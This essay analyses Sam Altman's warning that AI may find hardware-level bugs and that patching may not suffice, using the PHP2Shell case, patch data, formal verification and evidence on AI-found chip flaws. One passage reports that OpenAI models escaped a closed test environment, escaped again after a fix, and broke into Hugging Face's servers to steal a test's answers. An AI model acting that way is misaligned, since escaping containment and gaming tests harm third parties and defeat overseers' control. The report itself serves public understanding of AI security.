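Suppose an accountancy firm keeps its clients' files on a rented server. To guard against stolen passwords, bugs in its accounting program and dishonest employees, it requires long passwords, installs updates within a day and logs who opens which file. It shares the physical machine with strangers, as is usual with cheap hosting, and assumes that the processor keeps the firm's data separate from theirs.

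Suppose the processor has a fault that lets one customer read another's memory. A stranger rents space on the same machine and copies the firm's client files. Nobody stole a password, the accounting program had no bug and every employee was honest. The firm's precautions all worked, but it hadn't planned for this kind of attack.

An attack can be missing from the list because nobody has thought of it. Almost nobody had thought of Spectre before 2017. An attack can also be missing because defenders have decided it is too difficult or expensive for anyone to use against them, as a small firm would reasonably decide about processor flaws today. AI might discover new kinds of attack or make known ones cheap, and Altman's phrase covers both possibilities. The second is less of a leap, and it is close to what David Weston of Microsoft had argued about software in August.

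It also depends on whose threat model he meant. Chipmakers and the companies that run large data centres have had to plan for flaws of this type since Meltdown and Spectre, so a new processor flaw would be a bad but familiar problem for them. The accountancy firm has made no plans and could do little with a warning except ask its hosting company how it would respond.

### What Altman did not specify

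Altman does not name a chip or manufacturer in any of the accounts, or say which AI model might find the hardware flaws. He also does not say how many flaws there might be or when he expects anyone to find them.

He also did not explain what he counted as hardware-level, and how worried people should be depends heavily on that. In conversation, the term could mean a flaw in firmware, in a processor's design or in the physics of memory cells. Dealing with the flaw could involve anything from a few minutes' inconvenience to replacing the machine.

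Altman also didn't say how an attacker would reach such a flaw. A flaw that can be exploited over the internet puts every connected device at risk, so it threatens far more people than one that requires an attacker to spend time alone with the computer and open it up. Nor did he say whether he expected a model to find these bugs by itself or with a team of chip specialists directing it, a question the PHP case also left open.

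Altman left so much unspecified that his remark is nearly impossible to score as a prediction. If an AI model found one minor firmware bug in 2031, he could say he had been right. The remark was a spoken answer to a roomful of students, so nobody should hold it to the standard of a technical paper or cite it as evidence about any particular device.

### OpenAI's knowledge and interests

Altman is better placed than almost anyone to make this forecast. OpenAI tests its models before releasing them, so its staff see what the next generation can do before outsiders do. The company also learns of vulnerabilities long before the public. It knew about the PHP problem ten weeks before nearly everyone whose website depended on PHP.

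Those ten weeks also show why we can infer little from what Altman leaves out. When he warned Axios about the next generation of models on 2 September, OpenAI had already reported the PHP flaw, but the public did not learn of it for another seven weeks. If OpenAI had found a serious processor flaw by October, coordinated disclosure would have required the same silence. He would have said the same thing if OpenAI had found nothing, so his failure to name a chip is not evidence either way. His remark is a modest reason to expect AI to find hardware flaws in future, but hardly any reason to think it had already found them.

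Altman also has an interest in the matter. OpenAI supplies AI for defence, including the tool that PHP's security team uses to check whether reported flaws are real, so it stands to benefit from his advice to defend with AI. Dellinger compared OpenAI to an arms dealer supplying both sides of a war. In August, AppleInsider's *Sam Altman needs to put up or shut up about AI hacking* (2026) had already attacked Altman and AI companies for demanding a public effort against a hacking problem that, in its view, they had all enabled.

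OpenAI also hopes to sell shares to the public, and Dellinger suspected that this had led Altman to play down the danger in the past, because admitting its full extent might have prompted calls to slow AI development. The usual complaint is nearly the opposite, that AI executives exaggerate the dangers of their products to make them sound powerful. Both incentives are real, so it is hard to say which way his forecast is likely to be biased. Altman's personal stake is less direct than that of most chief executives because he holds no equity in OpenAI. *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second* (Dina, 2026) quotes his answer to Vanity Fair about what happens if the share price drops: "then it falls". But he still runs the company and benefits from its success in other ways.

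Altman's conflict of interest affects his proposed remedy more than his diagnosis. Weston had also concluded that faster patching was not enough, so the diagnosis has some support from outside OpenAI. Weston has a commercial interest too, because Microsoft sells security products, but the remedies he proposed do not depend on buying access to an OpenAI model. Altman's remedy matches what OpenAI sells, and he gave the students almost no detail to judge it by.

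OpenAI's security record also weakens Altman's standing to lecture other organisations. The company had urged the whole industry to adopt chain-of-thought monitoring, which means checking the reasoning a model produces as it works. According to Dellinger, it had not set up such monitoring for its own training runs when its agents hacked Hugging Face. Dellinger also cites an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, which found that OpenAI knew before the attack that its agents had escaped from their closed test environment. The company had patched the flaw that let them out, but the agents escaped again and carried out the attack. The incident is embarrassing for Altman, who accuses other leaders of patching a few bugs and moving on, but it illustrates his argument better than any example he is reported to have given at Stanford.

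## How the press reported the remarks and linked them to PHP

Three outlets reported Altman's answer on cybersecurity between 23 and 25 October, and each gave a different impression of his warning. Dellinger's article for the technology site Gizmodo focused on patching and didn't mention hardware. RT en Español led with Altman saying he had no strong enough word. Only EconoTimes made hardware the main story.

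| | Dellinger, 23 October | RT en Español, 24 October | EconoTimes, 25 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline | Patching all the bugs will no longer work | Altman has no word for the problem | AI may find hardware bugs, and patching may not suffice |
| Hardware remark | Absent | Quoted in Spanish, as something models "podrán" (will be able to) do | Paraphrased, with "may" and "could" |
| "Dramatic enough word" | Quoted | Quoted | Absent |
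| Doubt about patching | Quoted | Quoted | Quoted |
| Criticism of Altman | Much of the article | None | None |
| PHP | Absent | Absent | Absent |

EconoTimes also changed the argument slightly. Its opening sentence says that AI may complicate cybersecurity because models could find hardware weaknesses, and its headline mentions hardware bugs alongside the limits of patching. A reader would naturally conclude that patching will fail because nobody can patch a chip, which is not what Altman argued. The item takes about a minute to read and carries an AI-generated picture of the audience, so its exact wording supports only weak conclusions.

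RT quoted more of the hardware remark than any other outlet, but it put the words about bugs outside the normal threat model in bold and left the hardware example in ordinary type.

Dellinger's omission is more informative. The Gizmodo article includes the video and quotes Altman at length, so Dellinger presumably heard the hardware remark and chose to leave it out. A technology reporter who had heard the head of OpenAI reveal that AI was finding holes in computer chips would have led with it, so the omission modestly supports reading the remark as a loose forecast.

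Fore covered the same conversation for Fortune under a headline about Altman's disappointment in Gen Z. The Polish games site GRYOnline.pl led, like RT, with the missing word, but according to its summary, Altman thinks people talk too little about using AI to build new kinds of cyberdefence. In RT's version, he is amazed at how little attention "it" is getting, just after mentioning both the new shield and the huge security problem. "It" could mean either, so Altman may have been warning about the problem or, if he meant the shield, doing something closer to promoting his industry's products.

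### From "may find" to "is finding"

None of the three accounts says that AI is already finding hardware bugs, and it is hard to find any report from that week that does. The closest is a Hebrew report from 28 October, *סם אלטמן* (הטוני, 2026), which quoted Altman as shocked by the number of vulnerabilities that AI systems are discovering. He used the present tense, but he was talking about vulnerabilities in general. He was probably also speaking on another occasion, because he went on to say that the only way through was to find and fix all these problems, which is close to the opposite of what he had told the students.

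A day earlier, *OpenAI’s Sam Altman urges companies to focus on AI security threat* (Nagraj, 2026) reported a similar warning, along with news that businesses and other users were adopting GPT-6 quickly. That headline doesn't mention chips either.

The forecast could still turn into a report of something already happening. Only the reporter's own words put RT's quotation in the future, and anyone shortening the sentence would probably drop them first. That would leave something like "AI finding crazy bugs at the hardware level", which can describe either the present or the future.

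Readers would then have seen that phrase in a week full of stories about what AI had already found. Constantin's article on PHP, for example, had a headline about "two critical bugs AI found first". After a few such stories, it seems natural to read the hardware remark as "is finding" too, even if nobody along the way lied or was especially careless.

A hospital or a bank has reason to ask its suppliers how they would cope if AI may one day find hardware flaws, but if AI is already finding them, the urgent question is which chips are affected. None of the three reports raises that question.

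### Where the link to PHP comes from

Reports that expressly tie the Stanford remarks to PHP are hard to find as well. A week later, on the podcast Cheeky Pint, Stripe co-founder John Collison asked Altman about "PHP week". Altman began his explanation by saying that people had known for a while that models were getting good at finding vulnerabilities, and that the models were still improving. He had made the same argument at Stanford, but his use of it to explain PHP week is not evidence that he had PHP in mind when he mentioned hardware to the students.

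Reporters made part of the link to PHP through the background they included. Dellinger opened by writing that every day seemed to bring a new, "potentially internet-shattering" security problem that AI had discovered or exploited. The article never names PHP, but it appeared two days after the PHP emergency, and most readers would have known what he meant. EconoTimes instead gave as background a research agenda on AI security shared by the University of Hong Kong and an industry alliance.

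The rest of the link comes from stories that ran side by side:

- Fortune illustrated Jacobson's explanation of the PHP flaw with a photograph of Altman, taken at the end of September before OpenAI's developer conference. Gizmodo and RT both illustrated their Stanford stories with pictures by the same photographer.
- Below its Altman item, EconoTimes offered a story about another critical flaw that an OpenAI review had found, this one in Brotli, software that compresses web data. The patches for it also came out on 21 October.
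- On 23 October Albergotti (2026), in *Human complacency creates the AI age’s biggest problems*, blamed complacency in a column about the PHP bugs, much as Altman had blamed leaders for moving on.

Calif and OpenAI had reported the bugs in August, but Albergotti wrote in his summary that OpenAI's models discovered them "this week". This small error makes the discovery seem to coincide with Altman's warning, as if he were reacting to it.

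Linking the two stories is partly reasonable, since OpenAI's model helped find the flaws, Altman runs OpenAI, and both stories were about AI and security. But a reader who remembers "OpenAI", "huge bug" and "hardware" from the same few days could easily combine them into an event that no one reported.

### What the PHP case can support

PHP2Shell supports Altman's claim that the bugs of the spring were not the last, and it suggests where more may come from. PHP's developers had noticed the underlying problem in 2024, and most old software has some similar oddity that nobody has fixed. If AI makes it easy to learn which oddities are dangerous, many sensible decisions to put off fixing them will turn out badly.

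AI had a narrower role in the PHP discovery than some headlines suggest. A Chinese account from 22 October, 虎嗅网's *全球70% 网站一夜告急，日本首相催打补丁，详解PHP暴雷事件始末* (2026), explains that AI mainly shortened the step from noticing something strange to proving that an attacker could use it. People still had to review and test the results. Jacobson similarly wrote that AI "helped researchers find it". The Chinese account also lists both Google's Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-5.6 Sol among the models researchers used to confirm ways of attacking PHP. The use of a Google model makes Altman's general warning more credible, because the evidence does not rest only on OpenAI's claims about its own models.

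The PHP case doesn't support the hardware claim, because the flaws are in software and a patch fixes them. PHP's source code is also public, so a model can read all of it, and researchers can run the program as often as they like on an ordinary computer. Most commercial chip designs, by contrast, are trade secrets, and testing for some kinds of flaw requires the physical chip. Skill at finding bugs is plausibly general, so a model that gets better at finding them in PHP will probably get better at finding them in processors too, and Altman may well have been thinking this. But that argument rests on the overall progress of AI, and PHP adds little to the evidence already provided by the hundreds of bugs Mozilla fixed in the spring.

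The response to the PHP bug is evidence against Altman's complaint about a lack of attention. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, personally posted a warning on X before the patch was out. She asked people to check whether their public websites used PHP, to prepare to install the fix at 11 that night, Japanese time, and to consider suspending their sites if they could not install it promptly. Altman could answer that an emergency response is not preparation, and that leaders who rush to patch one bug may well move on again afterwards. He might be right, but his complaint would then be about what leaders do after they notice a problem.

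### Whether patches arrive in time

The leak and the early attacks are more relevant to Altman's doubts about patching. Somebody tried to exploit the flaws four days before a fix was public, and the figures on who then installed the fix are not encouraging. The Chinese security company Qi An Xin surveyed PHP systems in China that anyone can reach over the internet, and 李 (2026) published the survey on 2 November in *AI攻破PHP，是1500亿对70万的碾压*.

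| PHP version | Share with the fix, about 12 days after release |
|---|---|
| 8.5 | About 90% |
| 8.4 | 45.4% |
| 8.2 | 10% |
| 8.1 and older | No official patch |

The last row is worrying because versions 8.1 and older made up 80.7 percent of the systems surveyed. Even if every owner of a supported version had updated on the first night, about four systems in five would still have had no official patch. Their owners can upgrade or try an unofficial patch, but upgrading may break the website, and many of these sites have probably been unmaintained for years. For those owners, a software flaw is almost as hard to deal with as a hardware one, because the maker will not repair what they have and they must replace it. These figures may not hold outside China.

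李 also reports Chainguard's response to the PHP Foundation's accusation that it had published the fix too early. Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, said there was evidence that attackers were already exploiting the flaws. Amazon's record of an attempt on 17 October is consistent with that. But 李 reports that sensors run by the security company ELLIO picked up their first PHP2Shell request 55 minutes after Chainguard's release, and five and a half hours before the official one. The timing counts against Chainguard, but the CVE numbers and Calif's video were already circulating, so the release may not have prompted the request.

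This evidence supports a weaker version of what Altman said. A large share of owners get patches too late or not at all. Patching was still useful, because the biggest hosts had the fix early and few of the recorded attacks succeeded.

Cloudflare also gave website owners some protection that week without a patch. According to 李, it switched on a filter for all its customers, including those on free plans, about nine hours before the official PHP fix. Such a filter tries to block malicious requests before they reach a website, so it can protect owners who never update their software, though an attacker may find a form of the attack that it does not recognise. Of everything in the episode, the filter comes closest to the shield Altman wants, but companies were selling web filters long before models like GPT-5.6 Sol existed. The PHP case therefore gives him some support for the view that defenders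 need more than patches, but less for the view that they need AI to get it.

### Gizmodo's criticism and the Hugging Face incident

Gizmodo's subheading was "We're all trying to find the guy who did this", a joke about a culprit who joins the search for himself. Dellinger complained that Altman scolded other organisations for complacency when OpenAI's own safeguards had failed, and then proposed more AI as the solution.

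The failure happened in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased OpenAI model were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, inside a closed environment. They got out and broke into Hugging Face's live servers to steal the answers.

In a published account summarised by Tom's Hardware, OpenAI described the models as "hyperfocused" on the test and willing to go to "extreme lengths" to complete it. By this account, the models were pursuing the goal OpenAI had set, by means it had not foreseen, and had no wider plan to attack anyone. That is somewhat reassuring about the models' aims, but it only partly answers Dellinger, whose article appeared three months later and mostly criticised OpenAI. A company that tests its models on hacking should expect them to try hacking, and their focus on the test does not explain why OpenAI lacked the monitoring it had recommended to everyone else.

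Dellinger's criticism of Altman is fair, but Altman's warning can be correct even if he ignored it himself. The incident makes one part of the warning easier to believe. GPT-5.6 Sol helped to attack one company in the break-in, which OpenAI dates to 11 July. Calif then used the same model to help protect a large part of the web, by finding the PHP flaw that it reported on 11 August. This makes Dellinger's arms-dealer comparison look less like a joke, and it supports Jacobson's more sober point that attackers can use the same tools as defenders.

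There is better reason to be wary of Altman's language, because he may not be the best judge of how alarming the situation was. In October he could not think of a dramatic enough word, but in July he had already told the *Relentless* podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity", meaning the point at which AI advances so fast that people can no longer predict or control what follows. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes an expert who said the Hugging Face breach did not prove this.

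The complaint about offering more AI as the cure is harder to settle because OpenAI has also offered money. According to 李, OpenAI promised $1 billion in September to subsidise organisations that protect critical services with few security resources. 李 compares this with the roughly $150 billion OpenAI had raised during the year and with the PHP Foundation's 2026 fundraising target of $700,000. OpenAI could easily cover that target. The subsidy will be a decent answer to Dellinger if it pays for maintainers like PHP's, but if it mostly pays for access to OpenAI's own models, the arms-dealer comparison will be harder to rebut.

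## Altman's later remarks and the dispute over patching

Altman returned to the subject twice in the week after the Stanford video appeared. On 27 October he spoke at Oracle AI World, the database and cloud company's conference in Las Vegas, and on 29 October the podcast Cheeky Pint published its interview with him. At Stanford he had told students that patching would no longer be enough, but he had said little about what should replace it. He said somewhat more about that in the later appearances.

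### "Find and fix" in Las Vegas

Altman joined Oracle's co-chief executive, Clay Magouyrk, on stage during a keynote, according to Goldstuck's *OpenAI, Oracle, hand AI keys to the business* (2026). Other outlets reported his security remarks. In *AI安全威脅受關注 OpenAI奧特曼籲企業防範 GPT-6採用率飆新高* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of foreign reports, 商傳媒 reported that he told companies their most urgent short-term task was to understand and reduce the security risks from AI. Nagraj was almost certainly reporting the same speech, since both articles pair the warning with the rapid adoption of GPT-6.

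The Hebrew quotation in הטוני seems to come from the same stage, since its overlap with two other accounts is unlikely to be a coincidence. In it, Altman says the past half-year has brought enormous changes, the number of vulnerabilities AI is finding shocks him, and keeping up will take a huge effort. 商傳媒 also reports his shock and the effort required, and Goldstuck quotes him on how fast "the last, say, six months" had felt.

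Altman's Las Vegas remarks can be read as completing what he told the students at Stanford. The Hebrew quotation, which calls for finding and fixing all these problems, contradicts the Stanford remarks when read alone. But according to 商傳媒, he also said in Las Vegas that the repairs might need new methods, because patching holes one at a time along the whole supply chain would probably not work. Together, the two accounts suggest that he wanted to fix everything but doubted that patching one flaw after another would achieve it. This reading relies on a Chinese summary and a Hebrew translation of an English speech, so his actual words may fit it less neatly.

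Altman probably sounded more hopeful about fixes because he was sharing a stage with Oracle, a partner that was about to sell a service for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. That same day, Oracle announced AI Security Mesh, which uses OpenAI's security models to find and repair vulnerabilities in a customer's applications and infrastructure, in the cloud and on premises, according to ICTjournal's *Oracle et OpenAI s’allient pour détecter les failles de sécurité* (2026). Oracle gave no price or general availability date, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Requires Approval Before AI Security Mesh Applies Fixes* (2026).

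### Redesign on Cheeky Pint

John Collison and Altman talked about "PHP week", so they must have recorded the podcast after the emergency began on 21 October, though possibly before Las Vegas. When Collison asked why the PHP bugs had taken so long to find, Altman said one reason was that people "just hadn't really used" the models "to go look at everything out there". He expected many more serious vulnerabilities to turn up, more than even people who follow the subject closely expected.

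Collison raised the idea of redesign, saying that changing the architecture would be harder than fixing software but "a much more durable fix". Altman agreed. He said it would seem really hard without AI to do the work, and that people were increasingly talking about rethinking what a router, an operating system or an application is. Some startups, he said, planned to write an entire new stack, meaning every layer of software from the bottom up, which would have sounded insane two years earlier. He said he would bet on "a completely new sort of model of how we make systems and networks".

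This is the closest Altman came to explaining the shield he had mentioned at Stanford, but it is still vague. He didn't choose when Collison asked him directly whether people should rewrite PHP code in Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors, or improve PHP.

His examples also leave out the processor, since they are all software. A new operating system would run on the same chips as the old one, so it might limit what an attacker gains from a hardware flaw but would not remove the flaw.

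Later in the conversation, Collison asked whether AI companies had made a mistake by training models on hacking tasks through trial and reward, noting that the models' skill at hacking was not entirely accidental. Altman granted that people could fairly ask "who asked for this?" and said his field had done a poor job of explaining why the benefits were worth the dangers. His answer was candid but awkward for his argument about patching, because the speed that defenders must now match results partly from decisions by companies like his.

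### Why patching may fall behind

Altman and Microsoft's David Weston both think defenders will lose if they rely on patching faster. Their first argument is that AI finds potential flaws faster than people can check and repair them. Five months into Project Glasswing, only about one in eleven of the flaws reported to open-source maintainers had a confirmed fix.

Patching also takes time. Calif had a working attack 12 days after starting its PHP audit. PHP's developers then took 71 days to publish a fix, and about 12 days later, fewer than half of the Chinese systems running version 8.4 had installed it. Calif was on the defenders' side, but an attacker with the same model and similar skill could presumably have worked as quickly.

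The 12 days may also shrink. OpenAI believes that GPT-6 Astra, the successor it released in September, has reached its "critical cybersecurity threshold", according to The Star's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra model with cyber guardrails* (2026). A model at that threshold can find previously unknown flaws and build attacks on them without human help, so by OpenAI's own assessment, Astra can sometimes do without experts like those at Calif. The company paused some internal work on the model in August to add stricter safeguards.

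The 71 days will be harder to cut. AI can draft a fix in minutes, but PHP's maintainers spent much of their time on other work, such as making sure the fix did not break other people's programs and secretly getting it to the big hosting companies.

Some equipment never gets a patch. The Star mentions a spate of attacks on water systems, after which OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities technical help and credits to use its models. A pump controller in a water plant may run for 20 years, the operator cannot easily switch it off to install an update, and the manufacturer may have stopped writing updates long ago. A utility can use a model to find a flaw in the controller, but that is little use if nobody can fix it.

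Fixing hardware takes even longer. Suppose a company replaces a fifth of its computers each year, and its supplier learns of a processor flaw that no update can work around. Even if a corrected chip went on sale that day, four-fifths of the company's machines would still have the flaw a year later. In practice the chip would arrive later, because designing and manufacturing a processor takes years.

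Software makers cannot patch some weaknesses, such as an old account that was never closed, because the fault is not in their product. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, recounts in *The Defender’s Window* how the company's agents got into Hugging Face by combining previously unknown flaws with login credentials. He also lists "forgotten permissions" among the gaps that AI makes easier to find.

### Why the bugs might run out

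Magouyrk made the opposing case in Las Vegas. According to 商傳媒, he said AI had not created the problem but was helping to uncover all the security problems that had built up over the past 50 years. If a program has a limited number of flaws and its makers can search it with the best models before attackers do, that backlog can be cleared. The next few years would then be unpleasant, and the years after that much safer.

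Brockman takes a similar view but is more optimistic than Altman. He says that if companies act decisively, "we can make the internet more secure than it has ever been." An open letter from OpenAI, Anthropic and a range of cloud, security, telecoms and financial companies shares this hope but warns of a "limited window" to strengthen defences, as *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* reports. The signatories expect many attacks on hospitals, water plants and other critical infrastructure as hacking gets cheaper.

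Even if the number of bugs in a program is limited, patching can achieve little until nearly all of them are fixed. Suppose it has 1,000 serious flaws, and defenders and attackers each find 100 at random. On average only ten will be the same, so after the defenders fix theirs, the attackers still have 90 that work. The defenders would have to fix 900 to leave the attackers with about ten, which may still be enough.

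Real searches are not random, though, which gives the optimists a better argument than the one they usually make. Calif, OpenAI and Wiz all reported the same PHP problem within two weeks. If people with similar models tend to find the same flaws, defenders mostly find flaws that attackers would have found too, and each patch is far more useful than it would be if searches were random. The overlap also makes delay more dangerous, because someone else has probably found the flaw by the time the patch comes out.

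Three things weaken the hopeful case:

- Programmers keep adding flaws. More than 70 percent of Oracle's software is now written by AI, according to Goldstuck. If AI lets companies produce code much faster, they may add to the backlog while they clear it, unless the new code is also much cleaner.
- Repairs go wrong, as PHP's incomplete October fix did.
- Not every defender has the same tools. OpenAI is offering its newest security model, GPT-6 Cyber, only to a small number of approved customers at first, for fear of what attackers would do with it, as Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*.

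Companies like Oracle benefit most from using AI to find security bugs. Oracle says on its blog that it uses both Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's most capable models to search its own products and the open-source components inside them. A firm with that access, a large security staff and control over its own cloud can plausibly fix bugs before attackers exploit them. Mozilla can plausibly do the same, since it can send a new version of Firefox to most of its users within days.

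The optimists are probably right about software with rich or well-organised maintainers. Altman's pessimism fits other software better, including that in abandoned websites, old routers and water plants. It also fits chips, because finding every flaw before attackers do would be little help to people who already own the affected computers.

### What a different defence could mean

Altman's shield could refer to several techniques that engineers already know. AI might make them cheap enough to use widely.

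The simplest approach is to look for flaws before a product goes on sale. A model reads each change as a programmer makes it, tries to attack the result, and proposes a correction. If the search works, customers never receive the bug and have no patch to install. This saves trouble with software, but it is much more valuable for chips because the maker can still change the circuits at that stage.

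Rewriting software in a memory-safe language such as Rust is meant to prevent a family of mistakes in how programs use memory. In an older language such as C, a program can write past the end of the memory it has reserved, or keep using memory it has already given back. Attackers can use these mistakes to take control of the machine. Rust's compiler, the tool that turns source code into a working program, rejects most code that could make them. But old software has millions of users who depend on its exact behaviour, including its oddities. PHP's developers hesitated for two years over fixes that might break existing websites, and a complete rewrite would raise the same worry about all of the code. Rewriting also doesn't prevent errors of logic, such as a program that lets the wrong person read a file.

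Isolation limits the damage from flaws that remain in a system. Engineers divide the system into compartments and give each one only the access it needs, so that an attacker who breaks into the part that resizes photographs cannot reach the customer database. This helps even when nobody has found the flaw, which makes isolation the best answer to Altman's worry about bugs that defenders have not imagined. However, the processor enforces many of the boundaries between compartments, and flaws like Meltdown and Spectre let programs read data across them.

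### Proofs for 123 software libraries

The most ambitious technique is formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program has some property. An engineer writes a precise statement of the property, for example that the program never reads or writes outside its own memory. Somebody then has to prove the statement for every input it covers, and a separate program checks each step of the proof. Testing tries only some inputs, and automated tests kept missing the old flaw in FFmpeg. Any attempt to prove that the faulty line was safe would have failed.

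Few people outside specialist fields used formal verification, because the proofs took so much expert labour. The proof for seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced on 22 October that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, ready-made code that other programs use. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) adds that in some cases Claude first had to patch bugs it had found. Outsiders do not need to trust Claude's reasoning, because the checking program would reject a faulty step.

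They do need to read what each proof covers. One result covers single-threaded test programs, which do one thing at a time, built from a library for RISC-V chips. It shows that these programs cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. No amount of testing could give as strong a guarantee. The result doesn't cover larger inputs, programs that do several things at once, or flaws unrelated to memory.

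A proof about software must also start from a description of what the processor does with each instruction, and it assumes that the real chip behaves that way. Rowhammer directly breaks this assumption because it can change data in memory that no program has written to. With Spectre, the program does nothing wrong and the proof remains true, but secret data still leaks. Such leaks could also happen on commercial RISC-V chips.

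Chipmakers use similar proofs on parts of their designs before manufacture, and AI may let them prove far more. Formal verification is very good at ruling out attacks that defenders have anticipated, but someone must first think of the property to prove. Before 2017, almost nobody would have thought to ask for a proof against Spectre. Altman's warning at Stanford was about attacks that defenders haven't thought of.

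The proofs are still the best evidence for Altman's larger point that AI can change how people defend software. They come from a competitor, and they are the kind of work that would have seemed far too expensive a few years ago. But they cover only 123 libraries, far short of the whole internet, and most organisations will keep patching until someone covers the rest.

### The cost of haste

Oracle had been urging customers to patch quickly since the spring. In a support note that leaked in April and that SiliconANGLE (2026) reviewed, the company said new AI models were dramatically speeding up the discovery and exploitation of flaws. Oracle's Vipin Samar has since argued that organisations must remove any barriers to rapid patching, according to Cloud Wars.

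Some of those barriers exist for good reason. Between 11 and 17 November, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...* (2026) that the government and the companies had no evidence of a cyberattack or any link between the failures. Microsoft said that AI had not caused its outage.

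In the NSA's case, however, the US director of national intelligence attributed the outage to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found. Less than a month earlier, the agency had urged others to patch PHP. The NSA has some of the best security engineers in the world, so a small hospital that patches in the same hurry should expect occasional problems too.

One outage with a stated cause is weak evidence of how often hasty patches break things, and it would be a mistake to blame AI for all of that week's problems. The outage is also not an argument against patching, since administrators can usually undo a bad update within hours but can't undo the theft of files. The sensible response is to test patches quickly, and Oracle sells a way to do that. *Real application testing keeps AI-driven security patches safe* (Anthony, 2026) describes how customers can replay their live workloads, the real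 requests their systems have handled, to check that a large AI-driven patch doesn't break anything before they deploy it.

AI Security Mesh also requires a customer to approve each change before the service applies it, EconoTimes reports. After November that looks wise, but it adds a human step where Altman and Weston think defenders are already too slow. A bank can pay staff to review AI-written repairs overnight, but a small charity whose website runs on PHP will probably either install them unchecked or leave them until after the weekend.

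## Public evidence that AI finds hardware flaws

By early December 2026, AI models had found a critical flaw in code that most hardware makers use to start their machines, along with dozens of lesser flaws in code for security chips. Nobody appears to have published a case of a general-purpose model such as Claude, Gemini or GPT finding a confirmed flaw in the circuits of a processor already on sale. EconoTimes reported Altman's hardware remark as something AI could do. AI has already done it if "hardware" includes firmware, but the remark is still a forecast if it means the chip itself.

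### Silicon, firmware and chip designs

A silicon flaw is a fault in the way a finished chip works. One example is StackWarp, which Ruiyi Zhang and colleagues at CISPA, a German research centre, found in AMD processors from Zen 1 to Zen 5. Some cloud customers use virtual machines that are meant to keep their data safe even from the company running the servers. StackWarp lets an attacker get around that protection, as Zhang's team demonstrated against common login software. AMD has released microcode updates.

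A flaw in firmware or in a driver, the program an operating system uses to control a device, can be as dangerous as a flaw in silicon, but the maker can rewrite the faulty code.

A design error is a mistake in the plans for a chip that no factory has made yet. Engineers write these plans as code, often in a specialised language such as Verilog, and can correct a mistake by editing a file. If they miss it, every chip made from the plans will contain it.

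Some flaws are hard to classify as either hardware or software. In August, Intel (2026) published an advisory with "Processor Firmware" in its title, "Hardware" as its category and a microcode update as its fix. Flaws in the boot ROM, the first program a chip runs, are also hard to classify. Programmers write it like other software, but the factory builds it permanently into the chip, so a mistake in it is as hard to remove as a silicon flaw.

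### Finished processors

People are still credited with finding the silicon flaws that made news in 2026. Academic researchers found StackWarp and the Spectre variant that Kovacs covered in September. In a May bulletin on its server processors, AMD (2026) thanked three researchers at ETH Zurich for reporting two of the vulnerabilities and marked two others "Internally found". AMD didn't mention AI in the acknowledgements.

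Intel's *Breaking the Root of Trust* analyses five significant hardware vulnerabilities from 2023 to 2025. Their consequences include weaker isolation of virtual machines, compromised cryptographic keys and lasting control of a machine through forged microcode. Forged microcode is a particular problem because makers also rely on microcode to repair their chips.

The AI companies' own reports are mostly about software. Sabin's *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* (2026) counts PHP2Shell, a software flaw, among AI's most consequential security discoveries. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026), published on 27 October, describes five attacks on Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows and Linux that an unreleased model helped build. A week later, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* described an automated system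 that found 948 flaws in the Linux kernel and wrote patches for them in a single run. Each flaw could give an ordinary user more power over a machine than its owner intended. The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw.

That price is surprising, and it supports Altman's view that more bugs would follow those of the spring. But the publication, OpenAI's main one on security in the two weeks after his remarks appeared, had nothing to do with chips.

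Intel has been able to try AI on its own products since April. Manoharan (2026), in *Securing Hardware and Software for the AI Era with Project Glasswing*, announced that the company would use Claude Mythos Preview to scan drivers and firmware and do "exploratory work on select hardware". Intel's plans for the chips themselves were much vaguer than its plans for the code around them.

In July, another Intel researcher, Mhassni (2026), noted in *Software Robustness When AI Finds the Bugs* that Mythos had mainly found mistakes in how programs use memory. Such mistakes have made up around 70 percent of serious flaws at companies like Microsoft for years. Mhassni thought Mythos had made these familiar bugs much faster to find. They are quite different from the crazy bugs that Altman had in mind.

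Mhassni also described an experiment that tested whether a processor could block an attack on flawed software. Calif, the firm that later reported the PHP problem, had used an older Claude model to write a working attack on the operating system FreeBSD. Intel's engineers ran the attack on a machine that still had the flaw. It succeeded with one of the processor's security features switched off and failed with the feature on. The evidence is limited because Intel sells the chips, its engineers had to modify FreeBSD to use the feature, and they tested only one attack. Still, a protection that works on an unpatched machine is close to what Altman says defenders need. Relying on such features also makes chip flaws more worrying, because a fault in one could weaken the defences of every program that depends on it.

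*AI-Accelerated Vulnerability Discovery*, a mid-2026 survey by Arteris, which sells technology to chip designers, states that neither Mythos nor OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber had found a flaw like Spectre or Meltdown, a flaw in a phone's radio chip, or a flaw in the firmware that starts a computer. The claim about firmware was soon out of date.

The nearest thing to an exception in silicon is *μRL*, a research project from February 2025. It used reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, to search real processors for flaws of the Meltdown and Spectre type, and reported new ways in which Intel chips leaked data. *μRL* is AI of a kind, but a specialised search program, closer to the automated testers that researchers already used than to a model that reads code and reasons about it. The results were preliminary, and a leak in a laboratory is weaker evidence than a vulnerability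 that the maker has confirmed, rated and fixed.

Automated testing without AI had also found a new Intel flaw and new forms of Rowhammer, as *μRL* acknowledges. But such testing can't try every combination of instructions on a modern processor because there are far too many. A program that learns which combinations are promising could help a great deal, which is a decent reason to take the forecast seriously.

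### The 18-year-old flaw in server firmware

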